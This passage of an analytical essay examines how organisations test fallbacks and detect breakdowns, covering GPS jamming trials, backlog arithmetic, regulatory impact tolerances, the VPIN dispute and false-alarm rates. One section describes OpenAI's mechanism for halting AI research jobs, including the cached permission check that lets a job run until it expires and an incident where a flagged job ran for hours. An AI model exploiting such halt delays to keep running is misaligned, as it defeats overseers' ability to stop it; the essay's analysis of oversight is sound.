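*Pole Star*'s crew expected the jamming and could navigate by radar and landmarks. Even so, The Nautical Institute's *Staying alert to jamming and spoofing* reports that in live trials so many alarms sounded in quick succession that they temporarily overwhelmed the people on the bridge. A single cause can look like several separate faults, and a crew that had not been warned would also have to work out that the faults were connected.

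The trial also affected people ashore. Coastal traffic controllers rely partly on AIS, so they can see the same false positions. Port Technology (2019) adds that ships reacted differently, probably because they had equipment from different makers, connected in different ways. A shipping company therefore cannot assume that a drill on one ship shows how the rest of its fleet would behave.

A later trial tested a fix, a prototype that compared several sources of position and switched to eLoran when the jamming began. The ship's bridge systems kept working, as Riviera's *Automatic back up for GPS demonstrated in jamming trial* reports. Ships lost this fallback when Britain's neighbours closed their eLoran transmitters at the end of 2015, because a ship needs signals from several transmitters to find its position. An organisation has to repeat a drill when the fallback changes, even if the main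 system is the same.

### Measuring a fallback

The records of a drill are more useful if they contain numbers as well as impressions. *Time to notice* runs from the start of a fault until a responsible person knows about it. *Time to halt* runs from the decision to stop a system until it has stopped. The *fallback share* is the proportion of normal output that the fallback keeps up, and its *endurance* is how long it can sustain that. (For a clock that has lost its satellite signal, the endurance is the holdover.)

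Consider a welfare office whose software decides 1,000 claims a day, all on the day they arrive. In a drill, the staff decide 250 a day by hand, a fallback share of 25 per cent. In a real outage of four days, the backlog would grow by 750 claims a day and reach 3,000. If the software can decide at most 1,200 claims a day once it is back, it has room for 200 old claims a day, and the office needs another 15 days to catch up. In general:

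- backlog = daily claims × (1 − fallback share) × days of outage
- days to clear it = backlog / (maximum daily output − daily claims)

| Fallback share | Backlog after four days | Further days to clear it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4,000 | 20 |
| 25% | 3,000 | 15 |
| 25% for two days, then 10% | 3,300 | 16.5 |
| 80% | 800 | 4 |

In the third row, the staff work overtime for two days and then tire. A one-day drill could not distinguish this office from the one above it, so assessing endurance requires a longer drill or at least a look at the staff rota.

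Spare capacity after the outage can matter more than the staff's speed. If the repaired software could decide only 1,050 claims a day, 50 more than the office receives, a backlog of 3,000 would take 60 days to clear. The office should also check a sample of the decisions its staff made in the drill, since 250 hasty decisions may be worth less than 200 careful ones.

If the office deals with the oldest claims first, nobody in the second row waits more than three days. Whether that is acceptable depends on how long a claimant can go without money.

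### Setting the limit in advance

British regulators require financial firms to answer this sort of question before anything goes wrong. Under rules that took effect in March 2022, banks, insurers and some other firms must identify their important business services and set an "impact tolerance" for each, which is the most disruption the firm considers tolerable and includes a time limit. A bank might decide that customers must be able to make payments again within 24 hours. Firms must test whether they could stay within their tolerances in severe but plausible scenarios, and since 31 March 2025 they have had to be able to stay within them.

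A firm that sets its limit first cannot easily declare a bad result acceptable afterwards, as NASA's engineers did with the damage to the shuttle's seals. It must also assume that the disruption has already happened, so it cannot excuse itself by arguing that an outage is unlikely.

However, each firm proposes its own limits, and many tests are discussions in which managers describe what they would do. Such a discussion can reveal that two departments are counting on the same ten people. It is much less likely to reveal a forgotten skill, because people can confidently describe a task they can no longer do.

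A time limit can also encourage a firm to restart too soon. In 2022 the Bank of England ran an exercise about corrupted payment data. A bank that meets its deadline with such data may pay the wrong people, so a test should measure whether the restored service is correct as well as how quickly it returns.

### Thirty-five seconds

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes how the company contains models during research and after release. According to OpenAI, a central system called Control Room can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The output also stops if Control Room itself fails.

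日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) explains where the 35 seconds come from. The system that runs the models checks whether a job still has permission to continue and briefly stores the answer to avoid checking constantly, so a job that has lost permission can keep running until the stored answer expires. OpenAI is trying to remove this delay. The halt does not depend on each researcher having written a stop function, which is a clear improvement on Knight's improvised attempts to stop its router.

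But the 35 seconds begin only when somebody decides to stop. In an incident in September 2026, OpenAI's monitoring flagged a problem within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the job did not stop for two and a half hours. A faster switch does not shorten the time people take to find out what is happening and decide what to do. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports a target of raising an alert within 30 minutes and stopping the run if staff cannot clear the alert. The second part is valuable because the run then stops when people are unsure.

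These times can greatly affect how much a model does. OpenAI has used 10,000 agents on a single mathematical problem. If each agent took one action every ten seconds, together they would take 35,000 actions in 35 seconds and nine million in two and a half hours.

Control Room covers research, where a halt mainly delays the company. A model that hospitals or banks use every day is harder to stop, because their work would stop too unless they had a fallback. Outsiders could also learn more from OpenAI's figure if the company published how often it practises halts and how long the slowest one took.

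### Bans and accidents

Sometimes a regulator's order or a fault takes a system offline, which creates an unplanned test. On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over its use of personal data, and access returned at the end of the month. Researchers could then compare programmers in Italy with those in countries that had no ban.

Kreitmeir and Raschky's *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found that Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days of Italy's ChatGPT ban and then recovered. Their later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), compared the four days before the ban with the four days after and found no significant overall change in the quantity or quality of code. Less experienced programmers did better without ChatGPT, which *AI and jobs. A review of theory,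 estimates, and evidence* (2025) considers consistent with some experiments on junior developers. *Beyond Code* (2025) points out that such a short comparison misses any longer-term effects.

So estimates of the ban's effect range from no clear effect to a fall of one half. The studies used different samples and periods, and counting contributions to shared code is a rough way to measure work. The ban was also incomplete, because the coding assistant GitHub Copilot remained available and some people got around the block with software that hid their location. A sharp fall followed by a quick recovery might therefore show how long people took to find a substitute rather than how well they work without AI. ChatGPT was also only four months old at the time, so the results are a poor guide to how much programmers depend on AI in 2026.

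In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten frequent users of language models in South Korea to go without them for four working days. Most were students, and the rest included a junior software developer and an English teacher. They wrote in a diary whenever they felt the urge to use a model, and made 200 entries in all.

The participants often underestimated how long a task would take without AI. Some worked overtime, while others accepted a lower standard or put the work off until the study was over. Many found it awkward to ask another person for help, although some who asked got better help than they were used to. People who assume they could "just do it by hand" may therefore underestimate the time they would need, and may have lost touch with the colleagues they would need to ask.

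The study cannot show how common these problems are, because it had only ten participants, chosen partly for their dependence on AI. It also did not measure how much work they completed. Oh and colleagues interpret the difficulties as signs that people had adapted their work to the technology, not necessarily that they had lost skills. That is plausible for someone who is slow at searching the web, but less convincing for the developer who described being unable to "even catch a bug".

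Real outages are a better test because they come without warning. On 11 December 2024, all of OpenAI's services failed or slowed down severely for up to four hours and 22 minutes. A new monitoring tool had overloaded the systems that manage the company's computers, and engineers struggled to remove the tool because they needed those same systems to do it.

A fault at the internet company Cloudflare in November 2025 disrupted ChatGPT and many other services. Any company that used ChatGPT could have compared its completed work and errors that day with those on an ordinary day. This comparison takes little effort, but someone has to save the figures, and most people are busy with other things during an outage. It also needs care when one fault disrupts several services, because staff may have lost other tools as well as their AI.

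### When a drill is too dangerous

Drills can cause the harm they are meant to prevent. Knight Capital lost nearly $7.5 million after a recovery test because one trading desk was still using the test's made-up data. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986 during a test of whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps until the diesel generators started. Before a drill, the people running it should decide what would make them call it off and check that they can restore the system quickly.

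The people at risk may also have no part in the drill. British military tests sometimes interrupt GPS for drivers and for networks that need its signals. Ofcom's *GPS jamming exercises* (2023) describes an arbitration process for such tests that includes air traffic controllers, the aviation regulator and one of the lighthouse authorities.

Warning people about a drill or outage makes it safer, but also makes them look better prepared than they are. *Pole Star*'s crew knew why the alarms were sounding. One student in the South Korean study said she would not have taken part if she had had a coding assignment that week, so the study missed the task for which she needed AI most. Netflix compromised by running Chaos Monkey during working hours, when engineers were at their desks, but this does not show how well the company would cope at night. An organisation could announce the month of a drill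 but not the day, and gradually add drills at night and on weekends.

Switching off an ambulance dispatch system as a test would be too dangerous. A bank cannot lawfully let payments through without sanctions screening, so its only safe live drill may be to stop the payments. In such cases, partial tests can provide some of the same information.

| Partial test | What it can measure | What it can miss |
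|---|---|---|
| Staff decide some cases before they see the software's answer | Speed and accuracy by hand | Whether forms, phones and logins work when the software is off |
| One branch works without the system | The whole process on a small scale | Overload when every branch needs the fallback |
| Engineers use the real stop mechanism on a harmless job | Time to halt | Whether anyone would dare to stop a live job |
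| Staff practise on a simulator | Response to dangerous faults | Faults that nobody thought to simulate |

A drill at a single site can easily miss overload. If one branch out of 50 borrows ten clerks from headquarters for a day, the drill will probably go well. In a real outage, all 50 branches might ask for ten clerks each, and headquarters is unlikely to have 500 to spare.

Researchers could notice the fall in doctors' unassisted detection rates because the Polish endoscopy centres had days with the software off. Clocks allow a cleaner test because an engineer can disconnect one clock from its antenna and measure its drift while another keeps the service running.

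The welfare office could sensibly start by having staff decide 20 of the 1,000 daily claims, chosen at random, without the software. At 15 minutes each, this would take about 25 hours a week, less than one full-time job. The office would learn how quickly and accurately its staff currently work, and if they took turns, all of them would get some practice.

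## Can statistical signals give warning of a breakdown?

Drills interrupt work, so most organisations hold them only occasionally. Statistical warning signals would avoid this problem because an analyst could calculate them every day from records of normal operation. The best-known signal comes from the mathematics of tipping points, and researchers have looked for it in brains, beehives and drones.

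### Slower recovery

A welfare office that has lost most of its spare capacity takes longer to clear a backlog after an outage. Nobody could detect the loss on an ordinary day, because the office still decides every claim on the day it arrives.

*Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) describes a similar effect, critical slowing down, in systems that approach a tipping point, where a small further change in conditions pushes the system into a very different state, as when a heavily fished population collapses. The system recovers more slowly from small shocks as it nears that point. In many models the slowing starts long before the collapse.

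One could give the system a small push and time its recovery. But most real systems suffer small shocks all the time, and these leave traces in the data. In the simplest model, each measurement of how far the system is from its usual state depends on the one before:

next deviation = *a* × last deviation + random shock

The number *a* is the share of a deviation that remains at the next measurement. It also equals the correlation between successive deviations, called the lag-1 autocorrelation. If the shocks have a variance of 1, the variance *V* of the deviations satisfies *V* = *a*²*V* + 1, so *V* = 1 / (1 − *a*²).

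| *a* | Share of a shock left after five measurements | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 1.33 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 1.96 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 5.26 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 50.25 |

When *a* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance of the deviations almost quadruples even though the shocks are no bigger, because old shocks have not died away when new ones arrive. Shocks with four times the variance would also raise the variance of the deviations, from 1.33 to 5.33, but *a* would stay at 0.5, which would suggest a rougher environment rather than a weaker system. An analyst should therefore look for a rise in both *a* and the variance.

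### From ancient climates to drones

Laboratory experiments with lasers and nerve cells have confirmed that critical slowing down occurs. *Slowing down as an early warning signal for abrupt climate change* (Dakos, Scheffer and colleagues, 2008) reports rising autocorrelation before all eight ancient climate shifts it examined, including the one that froze Antarctica about 34 million years ago. The variance of the brain's electrical activity can increase minutes before an epileptic seizure. *Understanding early indicators of critical transitions in power systems from autocorrelation functions* (Ghanavati, Hines and colleagues, 2013) reports that voltage variance gave good early warning of voltage collapse in three small models of power grids.

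An experiment with drones is closer to the problem of oversight. In *Early warning signals for loss of control*, van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues (2025) damaged the propellers of a four-rotor drone in steps and analysed 247 flights. With 10 per cent of a blade damaged, the drone still flew almost exactly like an undamaged one because its control software compensated. Bainbridge warned about this kind of hidden fault. At 15 per cent, the drone occasionally flew out of control in demanding conditions, and at about 30 per cent it did so consistently.

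The autocorrelation of the drones' rotor speeds rose with damage. A randomly chosen value from drones with 10 per cent damage was higher than one from undamaged drones 59 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent of the time for drones with 15 per cent damage. Chance would give 50 per cent, so a single flight provides only weak evidence of 10 per cent damage.

As van Beers and colleagues point out, the signal does not show what is wrong or how close the drone is to losing control. It also requires a healthy drone for comparison. If a drone was already fragile when it left the factory, its early flights would be a misleading baseline.

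### The systems that survived

Many of these studies start with a collapse and look back for warning signals. *Early Warning Signals Appear Long Before Dropping Out* (2026), for instance, reports that 88.2 per cent of the students who dropped out showed critical slowing down beforehand. A teacher instead needs to know what share of the students who show the signal will go on to drop out.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 students drop out and 88 of them show the signal. If 5 per cent of the other 900 also show it, about two in three students with the signal will drop out. If half of the 900 show it, only about one in six will. Confusing the probability that a student who drops out shows the signal with the probability that a student who shows the signal drops out is the prosecutor's fallacy, which *The reproducibility of research and the misinterpretation of p-values* illustrates with a court case. Evidence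 that is nearly always present when a suspect is guilty may also be present when the suspect is innocent.

Studying only systems that collapsed can even create a misleading pattern. A system whose resilience never changes can still collapse after an unlucky run of shocks. Because several shocks in a row pushed it the same way, its last values are far from normal and close to one another. A researcher who studies only systems that ended like this will tend to find rising variance and autocorrelation. Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings demonstrated this in 2012 with simulated systems that had collapsed by chance.

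Other work has found both false alarms and collapses without warning. *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) identifies classes of systems that always show the signals, even though no tipping point is near. *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning* (Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos, 2013) describes fairly simple ecological models that collapse without the usual signals. *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching* (Watson, 2019) reports that in some systems variance and autocorrelation fall before a shift. An analyst who accepts either a rise or a fall as a warning can find one in almost any data, so it is important to decide beforehand which to expect.

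The fairest test is to compare systems that collapsed with systems that survived. Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues did this for honeybee colonies in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026). They first checked whether a signal was plausible, and found that mathematical models of a colony slowed down as the death rate of foraging bees approached a critical value. With 10,000 days of simulated measurements, the indicators reached statistical significance, but reliable detection required longer and denser records than beekeepers usually have.

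Finally, temperatures from real hives showed trends that resembled slowing down, but these were of little use for telling colonies that later collapsed from those that survived. A system can therefore show the signal even if the signal gives no useful warning. A simple fall in the average temperature did slightly better, though it was not a good predictor either.

### Did VPIN foresee the flash crash?

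Financial markets produce far more data than beehives, but a warning signal might not work for long in markets because traders would act on it. Markets may also not show critical slowing down before a crash. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical* found rising variability instead. Variability rose before every known crash in the study, but it also rose strongly on seven occasions when no crash followed.

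The most disputed market signal is VPIN, the "volume-synchronized probability of informed trading". Easley, Lopez de Prado and O'Hara (2012) designed it in *Flow Toxicity and Liquidity in a High Frequency World* to measure the danger to market makers, firms that stand ready to buy and sell. If nearly everyone else is selling, a market maker may be buying from better-informed traders, and may then lose money and withdraw.

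To calculate VPIN, one divides trading into "buckets" of equal volume *V*, usually a fiftieth of an average day's trading. In each bucket one estimates how much volume came from eager buyers (*B*) and how much from eager sellers (*S*). VPIN is the average imbalance over the last *n* buckets, usually 50:

VPIN = (sum of |*S* − *B*| over *n* buckets) / (*n* × *V*)

For three buckets of 1,000 contracts with imbalances of 200, 400 and 600, VPIN is 1,200 / 3,000, or 0.4.

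Easley and colleagues calculated VPIN in three ways for the E-Mini, the futures contract in which the flash crash began. They reported that all three measures had reached an extreme level, higher than 90 per cent of the values in their data, at least two hours before the crash. In an earlier paper, they reported that VPIN had reached its highest level in the contract's history by 2:30 p.m., two minutes before the crash by their account. They proposed that regulators use VPIN to slow or halt trading in time, and disclosed that they had applied for a patent on it.

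Andersen and Bondarenko (2014), in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, found that VPIN reached its record after the crash. In their reply to VPIN's inventors, *Reflecting on the VPIN Dispute* (2013), they count how many of the roughly 600 earlier trading days in their data had higher values. The percentages in the second and fourth columns are the shares of all values that were lower.

| Version of VPIN | At 1:30 p.m. | Earlier days with a higher value | At 2:30 p.m. | Earlier days with a higher value |
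|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the 2011 paper | 95.3% | 71 | 98.5% | 26 |
| From the 2012 paper | 78.7% | 189 | 94.7% | 49 |

VPIN's inventors once suggested halting trading whenever it passed the 90 per cent mark. According to Andersen and Bondarenko's figures, the 2012 version would have triggered a halt on about one trading day in six. VPIN has about 50 values a day, so it can pass a level on many days even if few of its values are that high.

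Andersen and Bondarenko also question what VPIN measures. The 2012 version infers who was eager to trade from how much the price moved in each minute. If the price stays the same, the formula counts half of the volume as buying. If the price rises by one standard deviation, it counts 84 per cent as buying, an imbalance of 68 per cent, and an equal fall gives the same imbalance towards selling. A high VPIN may therefore reflect little more than large recent price moves, which tend to be followed by more large moves. Once Andersen and Bondarenko took current volatility into account, VPIN added nothing to the forecast. When they used more accurate data on who was buying and selling, VPIN behaved in the opposite way to what its inventors had reported.

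In their rejoinder, Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2014) objected that the critics had attacked "a methodology we do not advocate". They argued that independent research and some of the critics' own results supported VPIN. Andersen and Bondarenko answered that they had tested both published versions. They added that López de Prado was affiliated with the laboratory behind two of the supporting studies, and that neither study had compared VPIN with a simpler measure.

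The critics of VPIN have the better case. A warning has to be rare on ordinary days and add to what people can already see, but VPIN's inventors treated comparison with existing indicators as irrelevant. On the afternoon of the crash, the VIX, a common index of expected volatility, was already unusually high compared with the previous month. At 2 p.m. it was near its 99th percentile, while the 2012 version of VPIN was at about its 80th.

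In a summary published by Imperial College London, Andersen suggests directly monitoring the standing orders to buy and sell. Standing orders for E-Minis had shrunk by more than half before the large sale began. But to use such a drop as an alarm, one would have to know how often orders shrink that much on days without a crash.

### Faster than a chess grandmaster

In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), Johnson, Zhao and colleagues looked for signs of fragility in very small crashes. They searched American share prices from 2006 to 2011 for moves of more than 0.8 per cent that happened within 1.5 seconds and were made up of at least ten steps in the same direction. They found 18,520, or roughly a dozen per trading day across the market. Some lasted 25 milliseconds, which is too short for anyone to intervene. Even a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds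 to realise that the king is in checkmate.

Johnson and colleagues found that very short events were far more common than those lasting about a second, and that their sizes followed a different statistical pattern. They attribute the difference to a change from a market of people and machines to one of machines alone. Very fast programs have to be simple, so many of them use the same strategy and trade in the same direction at the same time.

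They also suggest that small price jumps might resemble the tiny cracks in an aircraft's fuselage before a piece breaks off. The ten shares with the most jumps all belonged to financial institutions, and the period included the banking crisis of 2008. But bank shares were extremely volatile in that crisis, and volatile shares move by 0.8 per cent more often. The jumps could therefore be a symptom of a crisis that was already visible. Nobody has shown, either, that a price jump leaves the market weaker, as a crack weakens a fuselage by staying in the metal and growing.

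Later counts make the idea of accumulating damage less convincing. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) reports 526 jumps in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021, based on 100 heavily traded shares in each year. However, 444 of the 2021 jumps were in American Airlines shares on a single day, 28 January, when traders who had bet against certain shares had to rush to buy them back. Most jumps came just after the market opened at 9:30 a.m. or closed at 4 p.m., when there are few standing orders. The paper concludes that brief shortages of these orders probably cause many of the jumps, whether people or programs are trading.

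The 18,520 events are good evidence that markets can move too fast for human oversight, but they do not show that a rising number of them gives warning of a larger crash.

### Fifty-five false alarms

Even a good signal produces mostly false alarms if the event is rare. Suppose a breakdown happens on one day in 1,000, and an alarm catches 90 per cent of breakdowns but also goes off on 5 per cent of ordinary days. About 98 per cent of its alarms will then be false.

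| In 100,000 days | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 days with a breakdown | 90 | 10 |
| 99,900 ordinary days | 4,995 | 94,905 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms are right, or about 1.8 per cent. Staff would hear an alarm about once every 20 days, with roughly 55 false alarms for each real one. They might well stop paying attention before the first real one came, much as Citigroup's trader clicked past 711 warnings. For half of the alarms to be right, false alarms could occur on no more than about one ordinary day in 1,100.

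The alarm still has some value, because it raises the estimated chance of a breakdown that day eighteenfold. A response that would prevent the whole loss is worthwhile if the loss would be more than about 57 times the cost of the response. That could justify a five-second pause in trading, but probably not closing a market for the day. A review of ecological research, *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, similarly recommends treating such signals as a reason to investigate.

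A second signal with the same error rates would help a lot if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. An alarm that required both signals would be right about 24 per cent of the time, though it would catch only 81 per cent of breakdowns. But two signals often make the same mistakes. VPIN and a volatility index, for example, both respond to large price moves, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent signals.

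### Faults that don't build up

All these methods work only if something changes gradually before the breakdown. Scheffer and colleagues note that the signals cannot reveal a shift caused by a sudden, lasting change in outside conditions.

Knight Capital's failure had no gradual decline before it, because unused code does not wear out as a bearing does. Even perfect records of the router's output up to the end of July 2012 would have shown no trend, since the faulty function had no effect until the incoming orders changed on 1 August. The faulty GPS correction of 2016 and CrowdStrike's update of 2024 also took effect without any gradual decline.

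Robodebt gave no such signal for another reason. It used the same wrong method from the start, so its errors did not have to change over time. Monitoring for change cannot show whether a system was right to begin with. To find a dormant or constant fault, someone has to inspect the system or test it under conditions that would trigger the fault.

### Signals from AI systems

Some AI systems may also fail abruptly. *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (2026) tested language-model agents on long tasks in three controlled environments. The agents had to keep track of a changing situation, and the tasks varied in how much the agents had to remember and how strongly the parts of that situation depended on one another. Performance stayed reliable up to a critical load, which differed between models, and then fell sharply.

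A user who has seen an agent succeed at slightly easier tasks may therefore have little reason to expect the failure. Developers can look for the load at which an agent fails beforehand by increasing the load in steps. This seems more dependable than waiting for a warning during use, but they would have to repeat the test for each new model.

*Entropy Collapse* (2025) examines systems that lose their variety, such as language models trained repeatedly on text that earlier models wrote. It argues that, in one class of mathematical models, this collapse happens suddenly and without critical slowing down, so the usual indicators cannot warn of it. The result applies only to AI systems that these mathematical models describe well.

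*TokaMind for Power Grid* (2026) applies an AI model developed for fusion research to electricity grids, and uses indicators of slowing down to decide when to rely on the model's predictions. This could help an operator who would otherwise have to trust every prediction equally. The indicators describe the grid and the model's likely accuracy, but they don't measure the operator's own ability to notice a bad prediction.

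### Fragile systems and weak overseers

How close a system is to a breakdown doesn't show how alert or capable its overseers are, because they can lose their skills while it runs perfectly. The accounting firm's depreciation program worked for seven years, so a chart of its errors would not have shown what the accountants were forgetting.

Signs of weakening oversight have to come from the people and their procedures. Knight, for example, could have tracked the share of software installations that a second technician checked. A fall in that share would not have predicted a failure on 1 August, but it would have shown that the firm was becoming less likely to catch a mistake. If the share had always been zero, that would have been a warning even without a trend.

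Slower recovery might also be a useful warning sign here. An organisation could record how long its staff take to return to normal after small disturbances of similar size, such as a half-hour outage or an unexpected batch of difficult cases. These events are too rare to estimate autocorrelation reliably, but managers can compare the recovery times directly. If the welfare office needed three days to clear 600 old claims in January but six days to clear the same number in December, its managers would have reason to check whether the software, staff numbers or staff skills had changed.

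Recovery times can also be misleading. If staff approved the old claims without reading them, they might clear all 600 in an afternoon, and the office would appear to have become more resilient. To catch this, the office would also need to check a sample of their decisions, as it would after a drill.
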